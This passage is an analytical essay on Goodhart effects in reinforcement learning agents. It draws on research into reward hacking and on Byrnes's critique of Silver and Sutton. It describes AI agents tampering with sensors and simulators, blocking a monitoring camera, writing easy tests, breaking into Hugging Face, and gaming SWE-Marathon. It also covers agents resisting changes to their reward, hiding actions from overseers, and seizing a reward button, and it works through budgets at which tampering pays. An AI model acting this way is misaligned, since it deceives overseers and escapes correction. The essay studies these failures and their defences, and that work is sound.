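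Suppose a language tutor has up to 10 hours to fill with x hours of vocabulary and y hours of conversation. The student's exam score is 2x + y, while the goal, speaking ability, is x + 2y. Starting from zero, the tutor adds vocabulary and conversation in a 2 to 1 ratio until it has used all 10 hours. The exam score is then 16.7 and speaking ability is 13.3. After that, the tutor can raise the exam score only by replacing conversation with vocabulary. By the time all 10 hours are vocabulary, the exam score has risen to 20 and speaking ability has fallen to 10.

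This is an extremal effect, since the exam went from a good guide to a bad one once there were no spare hours left. It doesn't require measurement error or tampering.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. If the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ, training should stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · |R|

where |R| is the length of the proxy's direction. For the tutor, the right-hand side is about 1.34. The gain is 2.24 while there are hours to spare and 0.71 afterwards, so training stops just as the hours run out. The goal stays at 13.3 instead of falling to 10, although 10 hours of conversation would have brought it to 20.

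The experiments on the stopping rule used small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3% is weak evidence of how often real metrics fail in this way. The rule also needs an upper bound on the angle. Designers might estimate one from how they trained the reward model and how much data they used, or by evaluating the goal directly, which may be expensive. If their bound is too low, the rule may fail to prevent the fall.

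### How much a reward has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers an extremely capable agent that fully maximises a fixed reward. The paper compares two baselines. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and leaves the world much as it was. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective rearranges the world for a purpose unrelated to anyone's wishes. The paper defines a catastrophe as an average result below some threshold between these two.

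The main theorem gives the least information that the reward must carry about people's true preferences for the agent to avoid catastrophe:

I ≥ (1/p) · D

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an arbitrary objective would achieve, and it grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to bring about the first safe outcome on the designer's list and must know what to do instead.

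If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective scores about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the reward needs 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to write by hand, but a large company might manage it. The paper reaches prohibitive amounts by supposing that one safe outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes.

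The proof assumes that learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar outcomes, which is plainly untrue of human preferences. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same value. The paper argues that the required information would still be enormous, but it assumes that a whole group is no easier to reach than any one of its members. That assumption seems doubtful, because an agent that can't choose the exact sequence of events in a power grid over the next year may still easily be able to keep the lights on. If broad safe groups are easy to reach, p is much larger and the bound is much weaker.

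The paper's example is an agent that maintains the software of such a grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them. It also changes the simulator so that its code keeps passing. Loosening the thresholds is a causal effect, while changing the simulator is both causal and adversarial. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted.

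A further result in the paper, Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. If some of the available starting policies are better than others, then some reward function and some level of optimisation pressure will make the agent improve on the status quo, however little information the designer can convey. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that level. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. The stopping rule from Karwowski and colleagues is a partial exception, since in their setting it finds a safe point from a bound on the angle alone.

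How the designer limits the agent also matters. Goldilocks' Law uses a penalty for departing from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, which compares how likely two policies are to do the same things. Developers often use a similar penalty when training language models. Kwa and colleagues show that it can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose an action worth a million points has a probability of one in a billion under the starting policy, and training raises that to one in 100,000. The average reward rises by about 10 points, but the KL divergence is less than 0.0001 because the agent behaves as before nearly all the time.

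### A budget at which tampering starts to pay

None of these models accounts for the resources that tampering requires. The following example does, using invented numbers. An agent has a budget of B units. Using x units for honest work adds 10√x to both the goal and the metric. Tampering first takes 60 units to gain access, perhaps to a database. Each further unit used for tampering then adds 2 to the metric and nothing to the goal.

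If the agent works honestly, the metric is 10√B. If it pays for access, it should keep spending on honest work only until the next unit earns less than 2. Honest work earns 5/√x at the margin, so the agent stops at x = 6.25, which is worth 25 points. It spends everything else on tampering, and the metric is

25 + 2(B − 60 − 6.25) = 2B − 107.5

This exceeds 10√B once the budget B passes about 105. At that point the agent stops being entirely honest, and the value of the goal drops from about 102 to 25.

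Anyone watching only the metric would see no jump at the switch, because both strategies score about 102 there. The metric only starts to rise faster, by 2 points per unit of budget instead of about 0.5. In tests with a smaller budget, the agent would have behaved honestly every time.

In general, with an access cost F, the agent switches at a budget of (√F + 2.5)².

| Access cost | Budget at the switch | Goal just before | Goal just after |
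|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64 | 80 | 25 |
| 60 | 105 | 102 | 25 |
| 120 | 181 | 135 | 25 |
| 240 | 324 | 180 | 25 |

Costlier access postpones the switch and lets the agent do more good in the meantime, but it also makes the eventual fall larger. Doubling the access cost from 60 to 120 raises the threshold by only 72%, so if budgets double every year, the extra security delays the switch by less than a year.

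Capping the reward from tampering has a different effect. If tampering can add at most 40 points, the agent starts tampering at a budget of 144, where the goal falls from 120 to 80. The goal rises again as the budget grows further, because all of the extra budget goes to honest work. A cap is useful where no honest result could be very large, but for trading profit it has the drawback already described.

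The example assumes that the agent knows every cost in advance, that nobody catches it, and that it has no reluctance to cheat. It also assumes that tampering does no harm except by diverting effort, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed another company. If the agent were uncertain about the costs or risked being caught, it might switch later or more gradually.

### Does the damage grow with leverage?

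The cases from medicine, schools, pollution control and business can now be set against the hypothesis.

| Case | What the optimiser could change | Main effect | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness plans with normal errors | Nothing | Regressional | 29% of the attainable benefit |
| North Carolina's top-25 school awards | Nothing, since the state only ranked schools | Regressional | The smallest schools won 23 times as often as the largest, without being better |
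| A-Lab | The choice of compounds and recipes | Mostly extremal | 41 claimed successes, of which a correction confirmed 36 and critics accepted 3 |
| Ivabradine in SIGNIFY | Patients' heart rate | Causal | Heart rate fell by 10 beats, with no benefit in heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths |
| Bing's faulty search results | What users saw | Causal | Revenue per user rose by over 30% while the results got worse |
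| American monitors that ran one day in six | Pollution on monitored days | Causal and adversarial | Average pollution understated by about 1.3% |
| Chinese cities before automation | The reports | Causal and adversarial | Reported PM10 jumped by 35% once the central government automated the monitors |
| Suspected Chicago classrooms | Pupils' answer sheets | Causal and adversarial | A reading gain of 28.8 points shrank to 12.6 on a retest |

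The main effect changes roughly as the hypothesis predicts, though the definitions guarantee much of that. The size of the loss doesn't follow the same order. The losses are in different units, so they can't be strictly ranked, but American local governments, which had a good deal of leverage, distorted the average by about 1%, while plain noise wasted 29% of the benefit in the fitness example. People noticed these cases because something had gone wrong, so the table can't show how often leverage does no harm.

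Leverage gives an agent the opportunity to game a measure, but not every agent takes it. Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers cheated in only about 3 to 6% of Chicago classrooms each year, although many more teachers could have. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 took such opportunities in about a quarter of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 almost never took them.

It can also be unclear whether the leverage belongs to the selection process or to what it selects. The algorithm that evolved the radio circuits only selected among them, but the circuits it selected could pick up signals from nearby computers. Similarly, training an AI agent selects among behaviours, some of which may include tampering.

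El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a milder case. They drew 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm at random and picked the one with the highest predicted user satisfaction. The prediction underestimated how much recommendations change a user's taste. After 100 rounds, the user's original preference had a weight of 33% in her predicted current preference, but about 5% in her true one. Predicted and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across all versions, yet the selected version had a predicted satisfaction of 61,099 and a true satisfaction of 986. The best available version would have reached a true satisfaction of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems. But it shows that selection alone can lead to a causal effect if the things selected go on to change people.

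A more defensible version of the hypothesis is that leverage raises the largest possible loss. An agent that only selects from a pool can't do worse than the pool's worst option, but an agent that intervenes can create worse ones. The actual loss depends on incentives, the agent's dispositions and how hard each kind of tampering is.

### What a long horizon adds

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years. A longer horizon gives an agent more time to pay off the cost of access. Suppose tampering costs 60 points once and then adds half a point a day. With a discount factor γ, the gains are worth

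0.5 / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 that is 50, so tampering isn't worthwhile. At γ = 0.999 it is 500 and tampering is easily worthwhile, although the agent has gained no new skill or permission. A long horizon makes all slow projects more attractive, including honest ones such as building a railway to cut emissions, so designers have to make sure that the honest ones yield a higher return.

A longer horizon can also help the designers by bringing late consequences, such as users learning to ignore adverts, into the reward, which closes part of the proxy gap. This works only for consequences that eventually affect the metric, so the undetected lie about a battery stays profitable however long the shop waits. Longer delays also make learning noisier, because more unrelated events come between an action and its reward.

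A metric's meaning can also change while the agent is using it. In the urban school district that switched tests, within a few years maths scores on the new test overstated what pupils knew. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes a related problem in machine learning, called performativity, in which a deployed system changes the data that its developers use to judge it. The standard example is a recommendation system that shapes its users' tastes. The paper notes that this can happen within a single training phase if a system learns continually, which is how Silver and Sutton want agents to learn. A check of the metric in the first month may therefore be weak evidence of how well it works in the third year.

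The only direct test of the horizon's effect found it to be small. Karwowski and colleagues varied the discount factor in random environments and measured how far the true reward fell from its peak. The average fall rose from about 0.3% of the possible range for the most short-sighted agents to about 1.0% for the most far-sighted. The correlation between the discount factor and the fall was 0.07, so the horizon explained about half a percent of the variation. But these environments contained no records to break into and no people to influence, and their reward functions never changed, so two of the main reasons for expecting a long horizon to matter could not apply.

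### Can greater capability shrink the gap?

Stricter selection can also make the metric a better guide to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if both goal and error follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between metric and goal among the top options approaches 1 as selection gets stricter. This could apply where a few options are enormously better than the rest, as in a search for new drugs or inventions, because no plausible error would be big enough to make an ordinary option look as good. Even when the goal has the lighter tail, selection may do no harm until it is very strict. In one of their examples, it did harm only beyond about the top one in 4 million.

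Better measurement also helps. Karwowski and colleagues report that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found true performance declined less with larger reward models and more training data. In SpecBench, stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests.

These findings fit the budget example if we consider which skill is growing. Capability shrinks the gap when it improves honest work faster than it improves the alternatives. If the agent becomes twice as good at honest work, so that x earns 20√x, it switches to tampering at a budget of 162 instead of 105, and the goal value afterwards is 100 instead of 25. If it also becomes twice as good at tampering, the threshold returns to 105. If gaining access also takes only 15 units of budget instead of 60, the threshold drops to about 41.

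A coding agent's skill at its task is hard to separate from its ability to tamper with the measurement, because the skills that fix a database also help to break into one. The two may be easier to separate for an agent that tutors students for exams, since getting better at explaining grammar doesn't help it get into the exam board's records, provided nobody gives it access to them.

### If the agent is a tool, or a second party

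Where adversarial effects come in the order depends on how one describes the agent. If the agent is only the designer's tool, it isn't a second party, so the hypothesized order ends with causal effects. If it is a second party working for a reward, it can produce adversarial effects from the start, as the salesman paid per contract did by choosing his customers. The hypothesis puts adversarial effects last only under the rule for sorting cases, which calls an act adversarial if it is aimed at the measurement or the people who run it.

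The mathematical results divide in a similar way. The heavy-tail theorems treat the error as a property of the options that is fixed before anyone chooses, and Majka and El-Mhamdi say they do not model a malicious or adversarial player. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes only that the agent maximises the reward it has, so its conclusion holds whether or not the agent has aims of its own.

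The difference matters most for security. In the budget example, raising the access cost from 60 to 240 keeps the agent from gaming the metric up to a budget of 324. If the agent is a tool that searches a fixed set of actions, designers can measure that cost once and rely on it until they change the tool or its surroundings. A second party, however, has a reason to look for a cheaper way in, and will look harder the more the metric is worth to it.

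## Correcting the reward while the agent learns

The worst outcomes in these models come from agents that keep pursuing a fixed reward. Silver and Sutton instead want the reward to change as the agent learns, in response to what users think of the results, so that a mistake in it does only limited damage.

### A reward function that learns from its user

Silver and Sutton sketch a reward function that is a neural network. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. For a user who wants to get fitter, the number might depend on her heart rate, sleep and steps. Users also report how satisfied they are, and their reports adjust the network.

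They describe this as bi-level optimisation. Let w stand for the weights that the reward function puts on the available signals. At the lower level, the agent finds the behaviour π(w) that earns the most reward under those weights. At the upper level, the system looks for the weights that lead to the best user feedback F:

choose w to maximise F(π(w))

Suppose the agent wakes its user at five every morning to walk, because its reward gives steps a lot of weight. She complains that she is exhausted, and the weight shifts towards sleep. The agent may see thousands of step counts for every complaint, so a small amount of human data could guide much of what it learns.

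Silver and Sutton take their example of a correction from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine built to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. They reply that signs of human concern could change the reward function long before then. They argue that people correct each other in the same way after noticing that someone is gaming a target. They concede that, as with human goals, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

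Correcting the reward during learning has some theoretical support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes assumes a fixed reward, but they also found that letting people update the reward over time can lead to better outcomes. In the social media example, utility peaks at 1.26 when revenue reaches 1. If the owners notice the damage to the community when revenue is 1.5, utility has fallen only to 1.17, but if they notice when revenue is 3, it has already fallen to −0.77.

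### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who has long worked on giving reinforcement learning agents safe motivations, rejects the plan in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He first objects that an agent could manipulate the signals used as rewards. An agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could take the tracker from its user and attach it to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's sleep could drug her, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner.

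User feedback has the same weakness, because an agent can pressure people into giving good ratings or change what they want. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggested that a system could respond to people's signals of distress and happiness, but said he did not "want to claim that we have the answers". Byrnes replies that an agent could raise the reward by altering the people who give the signals.

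He objects mainly that the bi-level design only chooses among reward functions. He imagines a small learning system that sets weights on 100 signals, guided by two buttons marked "good" and "bad". If every possible set of weights leads to dangerous behaviour, which he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit", a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

The asthma example can show how far this goes. The heart-rate reward achieved a net value of only 0.1, because it paid the agent to discourage the inhaler. Now add a breathing test that inhaler advice improves and exercise advice doesn't affect. Giving the test 1.5 times the weight of heart rate produces

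(1, −0.5) + 1.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 1)

which matches the goal exactly, so the net value rises to 1. User feedback might well find those weights.

But suppose the agent can also tamper with the heart-rate monitor, and that a unit of effort spent on this raises the score as much as a unit spent on exercise advice. Then no weights match the goal, and the best achieve 0.75. If it can fake the breathing test just as easily, the best achieve 0.38. This is still much better than the 0.06 that heart rate alone would achieve, so some weights are still fairly safe for an agent with limited powers. But each new way of cheating makes them worse, and the model leaves out cheating that directly hurts people, which worries Byrnes most.

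Byrnes also doubts that correction will keep working as agents improve. Developers already train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again, and he expects this to keep working for a while. But an agent that plans well enough will anticipate correction and plan around it, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide what it is doing until nobody can easily stop it.

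The bi-level design may not stop an agent from resisting changes to its reward function. An agent that cares about its current function has a reason to prevent such changes, since a changed function would lead it to pursue something else. Current-RF optimisation, the remedy for reward tampering in which the agent judges plans by its current function, has the same drawback. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that user feedback could instead be the agent's overall objective, with the grounded signals as a means to it. Such an agent would welcome corrections that improve the feedback it receives, but it would have a reason to manipulate the user.

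Early failures may not give enough warning. Byrnes expects developers to remove the visible signs of failure and congratulate themselves. Suppose an agent has found 90 conspicuous loopholes and 10 hidden ones, and a round of repairs closes 90% of the conspicuous ones but only 10% of the hidden ones. Nine of each remain, so the agent has far fewer loopholes than before, but half of them are now hidden, up from a tenth.

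Byrnes's most alarming prediction is that agents whose motives come almost entirely from reinforcement learning would be callously indifferent to whether people live or die. He thinks today's language models get most of their behaviour from human text, and he counts their apparent kindness as some evidence in their favour. His argument applies less directly to future agents if they keep a large share of what they learned from text, as current ones do.

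He also accepts that continual learning repairs many errors. An agent may misjudge a situation that its training didn't cover, but once it acts, the reward it receives corrects its judgement. He makes exceptions for irreversible actions, such as the agent copying itself elsewhere or editing its reward function, and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids and so never learns about.

### A reward button held by a person

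A commenter under the post suggested that reward hacking might limit itself. If agents learn to write papers that look good but are wrong, they won't become very capable, and their developers will have to solve the problem before going further.

Byrnes disagreed, arguing that a simple method can get useful work from an agent with bad motives, at least for a time. A person holds a button that delivers the reward, with instructions to press it only when she is sure she won't regret it. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, she can wait until the money is in the bank and check how the agent earned it. The commenter objected that keeping people in the loop would lose most of the value of automation. Byrnes answered that the agent would do all the work and the person would judge only the result, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

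The button is itself a grounded reward. Byrnes compares it to controlling the supply of an addictive drug. The agent cooperates because it can't get the reward any other way, until it can seize the button or coerce the person who holds it. Keeping the button in a guarded bunker would postpone that, as a higher access cost did in the budget example. He also thinks the button would be useless for AI safety research, because experts have long disagreed about which arguments in that field are right, and the agent would learn to produce whatever convinced the person with the button.

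Waiting to press has another drawback. If she waits a year to make sure, the agent gets only one reward a year, so it must be able to learn from very sparse feedback and plan at least a year ahead. Waiting makes the reward more accurate, but it also gives tampering more time to succeed.

Sutton replied to the post on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. Neither Silver nor Sutton has since abandoned the larger project. Fortune (2026) reports that Silver's company is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself.

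When Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed described Oak Lab's plans to Sequoia Capital in 2026, they argued that an agent must keep updating its knowledge. The world is so much more complex than any agent, they said, that the agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation. The same argument supports updating the reward, though they did not discuss correcting an agent's goals.

One of their plans, to train a separate copy of a model for each user, could make correction harder. Javed dislikes the way Cursor pools data from many users, because he wants to teach his own copy without competing with 100,000 other people. But pooling helped Cursor notice Composer's needless questions, because it could see editing fall across its users. If an agent's editing rate falls from 80% to 70%, a sample of 50 requests from one user can't reliably show the drop, because chance alone moves the rate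 by about 6 points. With 50,000 requests, chance moves it by about 0.2 points. A company could still pool its monitoring while training each copy separately, if users agreed to share the data.

### Whether the correction arrives in time

For correction to work, someone has to notice the error, repair the reward and let the agent relearn before the harm becomes irreversible:

time to notice + time to repair + time to relearn < time until irreversible harm

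How easily an agent can meet this condition depends largely on how soon the consequences of its actions appear.

When feedback arrives within an hour, as it usually does for Cursor's coding model, developers can often correct mistakes in time. A programmer can undo a bad edit, and the company can retrain the model the same day. But some actions are irreversible from the start. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, retraining the model quickly won't restore the data.

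When feedback takes a year, the number of people affected matters more. Suppose 10,000 pupils a month start using a tutoring agent whose drills teach them little, and the annual exam reveals this after 12 months. If the repair takes another month, 130,000 pupils will have used the flawed version. They can still learn the material later, but they won't get the time back. If the company had admitted only 1,000 pupils until the first exam, it would have learned much the same thing while harming far fewer pupils. The drawback is that if the tutor turns out to be good, everyone else has to wait a year for it.

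When the feedback takes a decade, the condition is very hard to meet. An agent that makes one decision a day will have made about 3,650 before it learns how the first one turned out. If it plans power stations, many of them will already have been built and will be hard to change. Designers can use an earlier signal, such as predicted emissions, but that signal has its own proxy gap.

Silver and Sutton suggest that the time needed for physical experiments, such as drug trials, may limit how fast AI improves itself. This is reasonable, but slow consequences also delay the discovery of mistakes. Regulators protect patients from harmful new drugs by requiring trials before doctors can prescribe them widely. An agent giving health advice by phone could reach a million people long before the first results of its advice were known. Silver and Sutton also accept that people have fewer opportunities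 to intervene when agents work alone over long periods.

### Noise: measure again

If feedback would come too late, designers have to limit the damage in advance, and the right precaution depends on which Goodhart effect they expect.

They can reduce the regressional effect by repeating the measurement. Averaging four independent readings of each of the 1,000 fitness plans cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the winner's true benefit from 2.29 to 2.90. The loss compared with perfect measurement falls from 29% to 11%, but this takes 4,000 readings instead of 1,000. Averaging school scores over several years also helps, though a school then waits years for its reward to reflect an improvement.

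Shrinkage, which scales down noisy results as Meta's method does, needs no new data. If every option is equally noisy, it makes the forecast more accurate but leaves the ranking unchanged. It improves the choice when some options, such as small schools, are noisier than others. Neither remedy helps with a faulty sensor that gives the same wrong reading every time.

### Extremal effects: limit how hard the agent optimises

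Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit optimisation in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantiliser starts with a distribution of actions that people already consider fairly safe, such as the plans that human trainers write. It ranks these by the metric, keeps the top share q and picks one of them at random. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the starting distribution) / q

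Taylor's method would have helped in the faulty-sensor example, where picking the highest scorer among 100,000 fitness plans gave an average benefit of about zero. Picking at random from the top 1% selects a faulty plan only about 1% of the time and gives an average benefit of about 1.87. Without faults, picking the highest scorer would have given 3.10, so the method gives up a lot of benefit when the sensors work.

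The guarantee is a theorem, but its strength depends on the quality of the starting distribution. It also weakens over a long sequence of decisions. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence up to 10 billion times as likely as it was under the starting distribution, so there is almost no guarantee for agents that act for months.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, allow the agent to learn but penalise it for moving far from a reference policy, meaning a known way of behaving. They assume that metric and goal have a correlation r in the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy, then

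gain in goal ≥ (gain in metric − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

where χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour, including the situations it gets into, has moved from the reference. Take r = 0.8. If the metric has gained 0.9 and χ² is 1, the goal has gained at least 0.375. If the agent goes on until the metric has gained 1.1 and χ² is 4, the bound is −0.125, so the goal may have got worse.

The χ² measure also responds to rare actions with huge rewards, which the usual KL penalty can miss. In the earlier example of the million-point action, the KL divergence is below 0.0001, but the χ² divergence is about 0.1. Laidlaw and colleagues report that their χ² penalty reduced reward hacking more than the KL penalty did in four realistic settings, including training a language model on human feedback.

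Designers can use the bound only if they have some estimate of the correlation and the agent stays fairly close to behaviour people already know. Silver and Sutton want agents to discover strategies no human would have thought of, and many of those will be far from any reference policy.

### Causal effects: run a trial

The best evidence about causal Goodhart effects comes from trying the agent's intervention on a random half of the people and measuring the outcome they care about, as the ivabradine trials did. But SIGNIFY needed 19,102 patients to test one drug in one kind of patient, so testing 100 pieces of health advice equally well in separate trials would take about 1.9 million. An agent that can invent new advice every day will produce it faster than trials can test it. Designers could restrict the agent to interventions that have passed a trial, which would work for prescribing drugs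 but would rule out most of what makes a learning agent attractive.

### Adversarial effects: keep some measurements out of the reward

When someone may game or falsify the metric, designers need a measurement that person can't prepare for or tamper with, such as NAEP tests for American schools or satellite readings of Chinese air pollution. But a bi-level system learns from whatever it uses for correction. Once an audit changes the reward, the agent is partly training on the audit, and after enough rounds it may learn to pass it too. Designers therefore need a supply of fresh audits and must keep at least one outside both levels of the optimisation.

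Randomly checking a sample of an agent's work can deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. If undetected cheating gains 1 point and the checks catch 5% of cases, the penalty must exceed 19 points for cheating to lose points on average. But punishing the cheating that checks catch can train an agent to cheat in ways they miss, as filtering did in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment.

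### Multi-step exploits: approve each step

Some exploits pay off only at the end of a plan whose early steps earn nothing. A team at Google DeepMind, Silver's former employer, designed a training method for this problem, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe in *MONA*. Instead of crediting an action with all the discounted rewards that follow it, their method credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be:

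MONA credit = r(t) + approval(t)

In one test, an agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, monitored by a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in others. With MONA it didn't, because blocking the camera earned no immediate reward and was no longer credited for the boxes pushed in later. In another test, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA avoided this. With MONA, the overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as she doesn't approve of the step that sets it up.

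The tasks were short, and the method doesn't prevent exploits that pay off within a single step. It also brings back prejudgement, so an agent can't learn a long plan if the overseer fails to see the value of its early steps. Byrnes notes that Silver and Sutton welcome effective strategies that people don't understand, while the MONA team considers them dangerous. He thinks the method is too limiting and that general intelligence probably requires long-term goals, though he wishes it didn't.

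Designers can use different methods for different actions. The timing condition suggests requiring approval for steps that are hard to reverse, such as closing a power station or changing a patient's drugs, and letting the agent learn from consequences when mistakes can be undone. For example, an AI tutor could try thousands of ways to explain the Spanish subjunctive but would need a teacher's approval before moving a pupil to a different course.
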